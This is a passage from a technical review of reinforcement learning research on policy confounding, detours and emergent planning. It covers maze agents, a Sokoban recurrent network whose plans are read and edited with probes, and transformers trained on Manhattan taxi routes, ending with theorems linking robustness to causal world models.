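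Diversion, the third environment, doesn't require memory. The agent sees eight binary digits, seven for its column and the last for its row. The best route stays in the top row, so the last digit never changes along it. In the test, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row, where it needs that digit to know where it is. The agent can see the digit at that point, so poor memory cannot explain a failure.

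Suau and colleagues trained agents with two methods, using ten random seeds for each. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is on-policy, meaning it learns only from experience gathered with the current policy. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates action values with a neural network and learns from a replay buffer, which stores past experience, including data from earlier policies.

In all three mazes, PPO's score in the altered version rose at first and then fell as the agent settled on one route. This suggests that PPO agents gained some ability to cope with other routes and then lost it. DQN with a large replay buffer still performed optimally in both the original and altered mazes long after it had found the best policy.

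To check the mechanism, the researchers swapped the signal in the T-Maze agent's input and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal had a strong influence in the top right cell, where the agent has to choose a goal. This influence had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, while the signal's influence at the start of the maze grew. By then, the agent was using the signal to choose a route and then ignoring it. This is better evidence for confounding than the falling score, which could have had other causes.

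Unlike the open-loop robot arm, the T-Maze agent is under closed-loop control, since it observes its location before every move. Observing more often would not help it choose the right goal, because its policy has stopped using the one variable that distinguishes the two cases and relies on an inference that is no longer valid.

The T-Maze agent's mistake also resembles goal misgeneralisation, since it walks efficiently to the wrong goal. But it has not learned a general preference for purple, because after a purple signal the ice would cause the same agent to walk to the green goal. Langosco and colleagues built a misleading correlation into their training levels, whereas the T-Maze agent creates one through its choice of route.

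### Older experience and random actions

If narrow experience causes the problem, broader experience should reduce it. When a DQN's buffer is full, new experiences replace the oldest. Agents with a buffer of 100,000 experiences still performed well on the ice. With a buffer of 10,000, their scores in the altered maze fell after training had converged, and the researchers found similar effects of buffer size in the other two mazes. The agents' random exploration declined to zero over the first 20,000 steps, so by step 30,000 the small buffer would contain no exploratory moves.

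Continued exploration can compensate for a small buffer. DQN with the small buffer coped with the ice when the agent kept choosing a random action 10% of the time. When random actions replaced 20% of the PPO agent's own, its score on the ice no longer fell. The same approach worked in Diversion but not in Key2Door.

Figures Suau later published for a slightly different version of Key2Door suggest why. In that version, the agent can only move left or right, so replacing 20% of an optimal agent's actions at random still leaves it making the correct move 90% of the time. It has the key on about 99.9% of its visits to the cell from which it opens the door. The noise therefore almost never puts the agent at the door without the key, which is the situation it needs to learn from. In the T-Maze, by contrast, a couple of random moves up or down can leave the agent in a location that no longer matches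 the signal it saw.

Beyond a certain level, adding noise can change which policy is best, and random actions may be dangerous outside a simulator. Roboticists can also broaden the data by varying their demonstrations and, unlike with random noise, can choose which situations to include.

### The advantage function

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, examined a remedy that many learning algorithms already contain. Policy-gradient methods, a family that includes PPO, adjust the probability of each action the agent has tried according to a weight. One possible weight is Q(s, a), the value of the action. Another is the advantage, which subtracts the average value V of the state:

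A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Programmers usually subtract V to make learning less noisy. Suau showed that it can also counteract confounding. If the agent keeps only Φ(s), V is an average over all the states that look the same to it, weighted by how often the policy visits them. The advantage then becomes

A(s, a) = [1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))] · [Q(s, a) − Q̃]

where P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the probability of being in state s and taking action a, given only what the agent retains. Q̃ is the average value of the other state-action pairs that share the same representation. The first factor shrinks the weight of common pairs relative to rare ones.

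Take an agent at the door end of Key2Door that represents only its location and makes the correct move half the time. It has the key on 83.2% of its visits, so having the key and moving right accounts for 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416 of cases. That action has a value of 1, and the other pairs average about 0.477. Its advantage is therefore 0.584 × 0.523, or about 0.305. Suau repeated the calculation for more reliable policies:

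| Share of correct moves | Visits with the key | Moving right with the key: Q and A | Moving right without the key: Q and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 1 and 0.305 | 0 and −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 1 and 0.040 | 0 and −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 and 0.006 | 0 and −0.994 |

Using Q as the weight fully reinforces moving right every time the agent has the key, but does nothing to discourage it when the agent lacks the key. With the advantage as the weight, the mistake is strongly corrected, and the routine success is reinforced less and less.

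That correction cannot explain the whole effect, because an agent that makes the correct move 90% of the time is rarely at the door without the key. In theory, subtracting V does not change the average update. It matters in practice because training uses limited batches of experience, which may not include the rare cases. The shrinking weight on routine successes may be more important, since it pushes the agent less strongly towards a single route. Suau's measurements in the T-Maze fit this explanation. Agents trained with the advantage kept using several routes, while agents trained with Q settled on one for each colour.

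Suau tested PPO and a simpler policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, in all three mazes with ten seeds each. Agents trained with the advantage did well in both the original and altered versions, while agents trained with Q did poorly in the altered ones. In this version of Key2Door, the observation also showed whether the agent had the key, so the agents trained with Q had learned to ignore that information.

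These results seem to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which PPO failed even though it uses the advantage by default. Suau attributes this failure to the way most versions of PPO normalise the advantages in each batch, which removes the difference in scale. If nearly every advantage in a batch is about 0.006, normalising can make them large again. PPO again did poorly in the altered Key2Door with normalisation, but the agents coped without it. Part of the original PPO result may therefore come from a common software setting rather than from on-policy learning itself. The setting is not the only cause, however, since DQN also failed with a small buffer.

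Larger batches also helped agents trained with Q in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the T-Maze. Suau does not claim that the advantage guarantees a causal representation. The theorem assumes that the agent estimates Q at least partly from complete runs, because a Q function learned entirely by the network could ignore the same variables as V. All the tests used the same three mazes, which the researchers had designed to expose the problem. Suau and colleagues had already left open how common policy confounding is in more realistic settings.

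### Walking robots that take over from strangers

*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) provides evidence from larger environments. Lan and colleagues used several learning algorithms to train 160 agents to control four simulated robots, then had agents take over in the middle of other agents' successful runs. They used only the best half of each agent's runs for these handovers, so that the robot was in a state from which a competent controller could continue.

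On the humanoid robot, PPO agents failed in 3.9% of normal tests but in 81.6% of handovers from other PPO agents. For agents trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that rewards varied actions, the failure rate rose from 0.92% to 38.0%. Failure rates varied widely among the SAC agents, with a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. The four-legged Ant robot was much easier to keep upright, and its failure rates stayed between about 2% and 10%.

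Suau and colleagues regard these failures as a simple form of policy confounding, but the agents may have failed from lack of practice, without having learned to ignore any particular variable. Lan and colleagues saw that each humanoid agent balanced in its own posture and that different agents visited hardly any of the same states, so an agent that takes over from another faces an unfamiliar posture. The experiment did not test which inputs the agents ignored. It does show that an agent can score well along its usual path and still fail severely elsewhere, even in a fixed environment.

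Training from a wider range of starting points helped. Lan and colleagues sometimes restarted a SAC agent from a state it had visited earlier in training, choosing the one with the lowest estimated value from five candidates. After handovers from other SAC agents, this reduced the humanoid's failure rate from 38.0% to 5.8%, without harming its normal performance. Choosing the old state at random reduced it only to 19.7%. Starting from states visited by one other agent raised the failure rate to 55.7%, perhaps because the learner overfitted to that agent's style, while using states from 16 agents lowered it to 13.2%.

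It matters which additional states an agent trains on and how accurately it learns about them. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) added random moves to the replay buffer of a DQN agent navigating four connected rooms. Its performance hardly changed on the training layouts and improved slightly on new ones. But the error in its value estimates grew, because the buffer now contained states whose values it had not learned accurately.

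Their solution, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with pure exploration. The agent then practises the task from wherever it ends up. In the four-room environment, this improved performance on new layouts while keeping value errors low. Unlike a replay buffer, it also works with on-policy methods such as PPO. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not fully isolate the effect of value error, and most of their tests involved reaching a particular state. They also measured success in new environments rather than forcing an agent onto another path in a familiar one.

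### Planning with a model learned on the usual path

Planning would help the T-Maze agent only if its world model kept the signal. A model based on location alone would predict a reward of +1 at the green goal in every case, so a planner using it would make the same mistake after the ice.

A planner whose model is trained on its own behaviour can also have trouble with unfamiliar actions. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) studied MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model and searches it with Monte Carlo tree search. They trained agents on the control tasks Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and on the Atari game Breakout. From states on each agent's usual path, they compared the model's predicted rewards with the true rewards for every sequence of four or eight actions. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended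 to be.

MuZero partly avoids these errors by using its learned policy to guide the search toward familiar actions. When He and colleagues removed this guidance and let the program search its model freely, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Éltető and Dayan's block puzzle, habits saved the planner time, but the planner already knew the rules. In MuZero, habits also keep the search in the region where the learned model is reliable, which is less useful when something forces the agent out of that region. He and colleagues took their starting states from the agents' usual paths, so they did not measure how accurate the model would be after a detour.

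## A Sokoban network that learned to plan

Guez and colleagues introduced the deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent neural network, in 2019 and trained it by model-free reinforcement learning. Unlike MuZero, it has no built-in search procedure and was not trained to build a world model. Researchers later examined DRC networks trained on the puzzle game Sokoban and found representations of moves that the agent would make dozens of steps later. Reward alone can therefore produce something closer to a plan than to a chain of habits. There is less evidence on how much this helps under a distribution shift.

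### A game with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a walled grid and must get every box onto a target square. It pushes a box by walking into it and cannot pull. A box in a corner stays there, because the agent would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A badly placed box can also block the only corridor to another part of the level. One push can therefore make a level unsolvable long before the agent runs out of moves.

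In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC on 900,000 generated levels, each with four boxes and four targets in an 8 × 8 playing area. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. The reward did not distinguish irreversible pushes from reversible ones.

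The DRC's memory consists of grids that match the layout of the board, so every square has its own set of numbers. Each of the network's three layers has 32 of these grids, called channels. Before each move, the network passes the current board through all three layers three times, and each pass is called a tick. The agent's control is closed-loop because it sees the whole board at every step, but it can also keep a plan in its memory, which carries over from one move to the next.

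Guez and colleagues suspected the network of planning because it learned from relatively little data, coped with more boxes than it had trained on, and solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before the first move. DRC agents also rival or outperform MuZero at Sokoban. A sufficiently elaborate set of learned reactions might produce all of these results, so later researchers looked inside the network.

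### Reading the plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for planning. An agent must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let the result influence what it does. The predictions need not come from a separate world model.

They trained a DRC of their own and looked for future moves in its memory with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted, for every square, in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Another predicted the direction of the agent's next step onto it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. For each answer k, the probe multiplied the 32 numbers g at that square by a learned vector w:

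score(k) = w(k) · g

The probe's prediction was the answer with the highest score. A probe of this kind has only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, so it has little capacity to work out a route by itself. Probes given the raw board instead of the network's memory did far worse. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows tended to form connected paths from boxes to targets.

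Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on the hardest levels in the collection, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed moves and false alarms. The probe for box movements scored 86.4 out of 100 and predicted more than 90% of those movements 50 steps before they happened. The probe for the agent's own movements scored 72.3. The difference makes sense in Sokoban, where the routes of the boxes largely determine where the agent has to walk.

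### Changing the plan

A network may contain information that it never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether the DRC acts on its apparent plan by editing its memory and watching what the agent did. They built 25 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to reach the boxes, and another 25 with a short and a long route for pushing one box to a target. They then reflected and rotated the levels to expand each set to 200.

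Left alone, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares along that route, and a direction vector to a square at the start of the long one:

g′ = g + w(k)

They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

| Edited route and vectors used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
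|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These were simple levels, and the researchers renewed the "never" signal at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on 24,000 data points from difficult levels. Changing a box's planned direction altered its movement in 49.3% of cases, while the same edit with the agent probe worked in only 7.1%. Many of the box failures occurred when the new direction would have ruined the puzzle, for example by pushing a box against a wall that it later needed to leave. When the team counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without creating an obvious deadlock, the figure for boxes rose to 82.5%. The network's resistance to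 ruinous edits is some evidence that it evaluates moves, because a system that only followed the edited signal would have pushed the box into the wall.

### What the network does with extra time

The agent solves more levels if experimenters hold it still at the start and show it the same board several times. Taufeeque and colleagues report that six extra steps raise the success rate by 4.7%, and that the rate drops slightly beyond 16 steps. Their 2025 paper attributes the same gain to showing the first board ten times. A policy without memory would not benefit from seeing the same board again. But a recurrent network might benefit only because information needs several ticks to cross the board, so the improvement alone is weak evidence of planning.

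Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, or 15 ticks, in 1,000 episodes. Over that time, the plan decoded by the probes came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a corridor that the box would then have blocked, but within a few ticks the plan had changed to a longer route. In another, two boxes were initially headed for the same target, and the plan then changed for the one that had an alternative.

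Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that the network solved only with six extra steps. Without the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra steps seem to help mainly by preventing an early first push that makes the level unsolvable.

The agent also walks in circles, and most of this walking delays the next push until the plan is better. On medium-difficulty levels, the researchers recorded 13,702 cycles in which the agent left a position and returned to it without touching a box, losing 0.1 points per step. Most cycles began within the first five steps of a level. The plan was worse than usual when a cycle began, but it improved faster during the cycle. Its F1 score rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 at matching times outside cycles. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the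 early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with an equal number of waiting steps, the agent then followed the same path as it had after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of their network every million training steps, up to 50 million. The copies whose plans the probes could read well were also the ones that benefited from extra time. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

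### How a path forms

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan to individual parts of the network. They inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and classified 59 as path channels. In a path channel for "right", a high value at a square means that a box or the agent, depending on the channel, will move right from there. Anyone can read the plan from these values without training a probe.

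To check the classification, they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps but let them respond to the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the stored information in the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing it in 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%. So the agent depends heavily on a plan that it carries from one move to the next.

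The network builds this plan with convolutional kernels, small sets of weights that update each square from the values of its neighbours. The first kernels respond to the board and mark short path segments beside the boxes and targets. Plan extension kernels then lengthen the segments, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Leaving out the network's gates, their effect on the channel for "right" looks like this:

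R(x, y) ← R(x, y) + a · R(x − 1, y) + b · R(x + 1, y)

Here R(x, y) is the channel's value at column x and row y, and a and b are positive weights. If the plan is to push a box right from column 3, the box will arrive in column 4, so the term with a makes another push right from column 4 more likely. The term with b works backward from the target. If a box has to move right from column 4 to reach its target, this term makes a push right from column 3 more likely, because that push could bring the box to column 4. Other kernels pass activity between channels for different directions, which lets a path turn a corner. These kernels have smaller weights, so paths continue straight where they can.

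Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The same kernels spread those values back along the path and erase it. In one level, a path growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight on, because the straight kernels are stronger. It turned at one wall and then hit a second. Negative values spread back from the second wall towards the junction, weakening that branch, and another grew from the junction in a different direction until it met the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network kept the bad branch and planned a route straight through the wall.

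If two complete paths are available to the same box, their channels suppress each other until one dominates. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections responsible for this suppression in a level with two equally good paths, both paths stayed active.

Theorems that tie general competence to world models give an abstract reason to expect predictive machinery in a capable agent. The researchers found some in this network's weights. The extension kernels encode where a box will be after a push, and the negative values at walls encode which pushes are impossible. The researchers describe both as parts of a transition model, the T in Morris and Cushman's formula for a planner.

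The rest of the procedure is much rougher than that formula. Path values do not account for the penalty for each step. The network usually picks the shorter of two routes because the shorter one finishes connecting first, and the researchers could exploit this to make the agent take the longer one. In their example with two equal routes, a small built-in bias towards "down" over "right" settled the tie. In their 2024 paper, they had also looked for a separate value estimate for each competing plan and found none. That paper also reported no correlation between the benefit of extra time on a level and the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value.

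The DRC counts as planning under the definition used here, because it compares routes according to where they lead. But it compares them using rules of thumb it learned on small boards, such as "go straight if possible" and "take whichever route connects first". Those rules can fail under distribution shift in the same way as any other learned behaviour.

### Levels larger than any in training

The original network cannot act on a larger board, because its final block, which turns the memory into a move, accepts only a 10 × 10 grid (the playing area plus its outer walls). Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that block with probes that read the next action from the memory at each square, and combined the probes' outputs into a single move. They fitted the combination on 3,000 levels of the usual size, and it agreed with the original block on 77.9% of moves in medium-difficulty levels. The rest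 of the network needed no retraining.

They tried this version on a public collection of Sokoban levels, with up to 1,000 steps for the large ones:

| Size of level | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 × 10 | 221 of 486 | 45.5% |
| One dimension above 10 | 38 of 203 | 18.7% |
| Both dimensions above 10 | 64 of 484 | 13.2% |

The low score on levels of familiar size shows that size was not the only difficulty. The new levels came from a different source, and the substitute for the final block was imperfect. Even so, the network solved some levels with three to four times the area and number of boxes of its training levels, which a memorised sequence of moves could not have done.

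The researchers also ran a simpler test on boards with one long zigzag corridor, which requires almost no choice of route. The network solved these up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 upwards, however long it waited before moving. In 2025 they multiplied the weights of the extension kernels by 1.2, and the network solved zigzags up to 25 × 25. A factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 level. The rule for extending a path was evidently still correct on large boards, but the signal was too weak to sustain a long path. Training had only required weights strong enough for paths that fit on a small board.

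### A wall that appears partway through

The larger boards are unfamiliar levels, and so are the levels with five or six boxes for which Bush and colleagues also decoded plans. In both cases the starting layout is what changes, and every push still has its normal result.

In one experiment, Bush and colleagues added a wall after the first step that blocked an obvious route from a box to a target. The decoded plan at first followed the route, then changed to avoid the wall. In similar examples, a wall disappeared and opened a better route. The added wall is a forced detour, in the terms used earlier. A habit chain might also avoid walking into a wall, but the network revised pushes that were still several steps away. The researchers designed these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples establish that the network can replan but not how reliably it does so.

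Another hint comes from the probe interventions, in which Taufeeque and colleagues steered the agent into a poor plan. When they stopped, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. The agent was then starting from a position it would not have chosen, like a robot arm that someone has pushed aside.

None of these experiments includes a failed step, such as a push that leaves the box where it was. Legal pushes always work in Sokoban, so the network never encountered a failed one in training either. A completed move disappears from the plan once the network's input shows the agent and boxes in their new positions, and a move planned for a later box on the same square stays suppressed until the earlier one is done. This mechanism suggests that if a box failed to move, the old step would remain in the plan and the agent would push again. Pushing again would be sensible if the box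 had stuck only once, but useless if it had jammed for good. None of the work described here reports testing this prediction on the network.

Planning also cannot undo an irreversible mistake. Once a level has become unsolvable, the agent walks in circles until time runs out.

It is hard to say how much of the DRC's flexibility comes from planning, because the network also trained on hundreds of thousands of layouts and saw the whole board before every move. Suau and colleagues' agents, by contrast, practised in a single maze, where policy confounding made one input seem unnecessary. A fair test would compare the DRC with a network that had the same training and observations but no plan, adding walls or failed pushes during play.

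### Targets that cannot be reached

When the researchers interfered with the DRC's response to walls, it planned a route that did not exist. Other planning agents can make this kind of error without interference. Many of them use a generator, a learned model that proposes future states as targets, and then choose one and try to reach it. This helps with long tasks because the agent can work on one part at a time, but the generator may propose a state that the agent can never reach.

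Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, distinguish targets that cannot exist from targets that exist but are out of reach. They built a grid world, SwordShieldMonster, in which an agent must collect a sword and a shield, avoid lava, and then defeat a monster. The agent cannot drop either item. A board with no agent on it is an impossible state. A board on which the agent has neither item is normal at the start but unreachable once the agent picks one up.

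The error enters when the planner works out what a target is worth. The correct value of pursuing a target g from state s is

U(s, g) = r + γ · V(s_end)

where r is the reward collected on the way, γ discounts the future according to how long the attempt takes, and V(s_end) is the value of the state in which the agent actually ends up, whether it reaches the target or runs out of time. A planner that takes every target to be reachable uses the value of the target instead. If the target is a safe square beside the monster, on the far side of impassable lava, the planner credits itself with a position that it will never occupy. Zhao and colleagues call plans of this kind delusional.

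In tests of Skipper, an agent that links its current state and a set of proposed targets into a graph and looks for the best path through it, about 3% of the targets its generator proposed were impossible states, and about 5% were real but unreachable. A planner considers several targets at once, which raises the chance that at least one is bad. If 8% of proposals are infeasible and the proposals are independent, a set of ten contains at least one bad target about 57% of the time (1 − 0.92¹⁰). The planner then looks for the most attractive option, so it favours any bad target whose value it overestimates.

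Skipper already estimated how hard each target was to reach, but its training had left those estimates unreliable for infeasible targets, which the agent can never reach. Agents of this type usually learn by hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the agent happened to reach as if it had been the target all along. This produces many examples of success but none of infeasible targets, and more training of the same kind would not supply any.

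The remedy is a separate evaluator that learns how many steps the agent needs to get from a state s to a target g. After each step to a new state s′, it updates its estimate D:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

The step count is 0 once the agent reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends somewhere else. If the target is unreachable, the count never reaches 0, so the estimate rises with every update. The evaluator stores a probability for each number of steps instead of a single average, so the planner can calculate how likely the agent is to reach a target within a given time and reject targets whose probability is too low.

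This works only if the evaluator is trained on infeasible targets. Half of its examples came from ordinary relabelling within an episode. A quarter used new targets from the generator, including impossible ones. The remaining quarter used targets from other episodes of the same task. If the agent found the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another, pairing a state from the first with a target from the second teaches the evaluator that an agent with only a sword can never end up with only a shield.

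Zhao and colleagues trained Skipper on 50 layouts for 1.5 million steps, with and without the evaluator, and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. They then tested it on 80 new layouts, some with sparser or denser lava than in training. The agent always started as far as possible from the monster, with neither item. With the evaluator, Skipper chose infeasible targets significantly less often and performed better on the new layouts. The evaluator also helped LEAP, an agent that is more vulnerable because it plans a whole series of targets, and one bad target can spoil the series.

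After rejecting a target, the agent has to generate another or explore, which takes time. The evaluator is also learned, and Zhao and colleagues warn that with poor training data it can misjudge feasibility just as the planner did. They used small grid worlds so that they could calculate exactly which targets were reachable and check the evaluator's output.

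## Sequence models on detours, and theorems about world models

Unlike the Sokoban network, which sees the whole board before every move, a network that writes out driving directions must work out its position from the turns it has already made. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a network learns the street map. They trained transformers, networks that predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it, on taxi routes through Manhattan.

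The researchers started from real taxi records but generated the turn-by-turn directions, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SE", and an end marker. There were three training sets: 2.9 million shortest paths, 31 million "noisy" shortest paths computed after randomly altering street lengths to imitate traffic, and 91 million random walks, in which the taxi wandered before it arrived. The model they tested had 89 million parameters when trained on the shortest paths and 1.5 billion when trained on either of the other sets.

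On new pairs of origin and destination, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid, meaning they followed real streets to the destination. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest path 97% of the time. Nearly 100% of the models' top predictions for the next turn were legal.

### From legal turns to a street map

A high rate of legal moves doesn't prove that a model tracks the state it is in. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random ignores the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Similarly, many intersections in Manhattan allow the same turns, so a model can fail to distinguish two of them and still make a legal move.

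The researchers therefore looked at longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination should allow exactly the same continuations. The random-walk model passed this test for only half of the positions, and the other two models for 10% or less. If two routes reach different positions, some continuation should be legal after one and illegal after the other. The random-walk model recognised essentially all of these distinguishing continuations, while the other models recognised 20% and 24%.

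Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the random-walk model's routes implied. They sampled routes for 6,400 pairs of intersections and used real streets wherever the directions allowed. The resulting map contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's own error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model's errors were not just occasional mistakes on top of a correct map.

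### Forced detours

To find out whether this mattered in practice, the researchers forced the models off their routes. At each turn there was a fixed probability of a detour, which replaced the model's choice with another legal turn. In a random detour they drew the turn at random, and in an adversarial one they used the legal turn that the model considered least likely. They always left a way to reach the destination within 100 turns. These were the shares of valid routes, with standard errors of up to 5 percentage points:

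| Training routes | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Random walks | Adversarial | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

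A rough calculation suggests that a single detour was probably enough to make the shortest-path model fail on almost any route. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of routes of that length contain no detour (0.99³⁸), and the model completed 66% under adversarial detours.

The model failed even though the forced turn became part of its input, so it could in principle have worked out where the taxi was. A taxi on a shortest path never doubles back or goes round the block, so after one detour the list of turns no longer resembled anything in training, even though the intersection itself might be familiar. The model trained on random walks had practised tracking its position through almost any sequence of turns, because random walks include loops, reversals and overshoots.

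The random-walk model also had far more data, so the comparison is less clean. The model trained on noisy shortest paths was just as large and still collapsed, so model size doesn't explain the difference. That model also had more than ten times as many routes as the shortest-path model and did no better. The researchers saw a similar contrast in the board game Othello between a model trained on synthetic games and one trained on championship games. Forced moves hardly affected the first but made the second fail immediately. Expert play covers a narrow part of what is possible in the game, just as Suau and colleagues' agents covered a narrow part of the maze once they had settled on one route.

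### The map inside the random-walk model

Later work has changed the interpretation of the random-walk results. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in the internal activity of the same kind of model. From that activity, they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Given an intersection and a move, they could also predict the model's representation of the next intersection for 89.2% of the legal moves they tested.

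The model also used this map. In 200 test scenes, Beckmann and colleagues edited the model's activity to replace the representation of the current intersection with that of another near the destination. The model then chose the right turn for the new location in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection. A separate signal encoded the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

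The model's mistakes came mostly from losing track of the taxi's position. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the true position is weak, a different intersection can become more active. The model can then make a turn that is legal at that intersection but illegal at the taxi's true position. Many of these position errors do no harm, because intersections that allow the same turns have similar patterns, and the model can recover its position from a record of recent intersections.

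The position signal was weakest when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. These states made up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides, but 5.4% of states in the long routes used to draw the map. Repeated adversarial detours push the taxi into such off-trajectory states. This also weakens the argument from Vafa and colleagues' comparison map, which assumed that errors would be scattered at random. A model that has lost track of the taxi's position makes errors in particular circumstances, and a map reconstructed on the assumption that it has the right position will show those errors as impossible streets.

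When Beckmann and colleagues reran the test with 75% adversarial detours, the random-walk model succeeded on 63.1% of routes, more than the original 51%. Strengthening the correct position signal after every move raised this to 71.9%. The improvement supports their explanation, although the model still failed on more than a quarter of the routes.

They applied the same measurements to models trained on the other data:

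| Training routes and model | Intersections identified | Next intersections predicted | Success with 75% adversarial detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large model | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller model | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, smaller model with NextLat | 99.9% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

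The original diagnosis therefore seems right for both kinds of shortest-path model, which have poor maps and cannot handle detours. The large random-walk model has a good map but sometimes fails to use it. The smaller random-walk model has a similar map but handled detours better because it lost track of its position less often.

NextLat, a training method from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), also trains the network to predict its own next internal state. The paper found that deeper networks gave substantially better results. It avoided test routes that needed longer planning than those in training, so that planning failures would not be mistaken for errors in the map. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) instead kept the shortest-path data and trained the model to predict several steps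 at once. Beckmann and colleagues judge that the choice of data matters most, because every model they trained on random walks had a far better map than those trained on shortest paths.

### Robustness and causal models

In the taxi experiments, the models that coped with detours also had good maps. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general version of this connection. An agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, whatever its architecture or training.

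They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. An intervention is an outside change to how a variable gets its value. Their proof uses local interventions, which change a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing it, shifting it by a set amount or reversing it. It also uses mixtures, in which one of several interventions occurs, each with a known probability.

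Regret measures how much an agent loses by not choosing the best policy. If U is the utility, or payoff, then

δ = E[U under the best policy] − E[U under the agent's policy]

where E is the expected value. The theorem applies to an agent whose regret stays below some bound δ under every mixture of local interventions. If δ is zero, the agent's choices determine the exact causal diagram and all the probabilities for everything that influences the payoff. If δ is small, they determine an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing from it.

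The proof treats the agent's choices as measurements. Suppose a grower decides each evening whether to cover some seedlings. Covering them is worth 1 if there is a frost and −1 if there is not, and leaving them uncovered is worth 0. The grower should cover them whenever the chance of frost is above one half. An experimenter now announces that the weather will take its course with probability q and that otherwise something will prevent the frost. If the natural chance of frost is p, the new chance is qp, so a grower who chooses well changes their decision at

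q* = 1 / (2p)

If the change comes at q* = 0.625, p must be 0.8. When p is below one half, the experimenter can mix in forced frosts instead.

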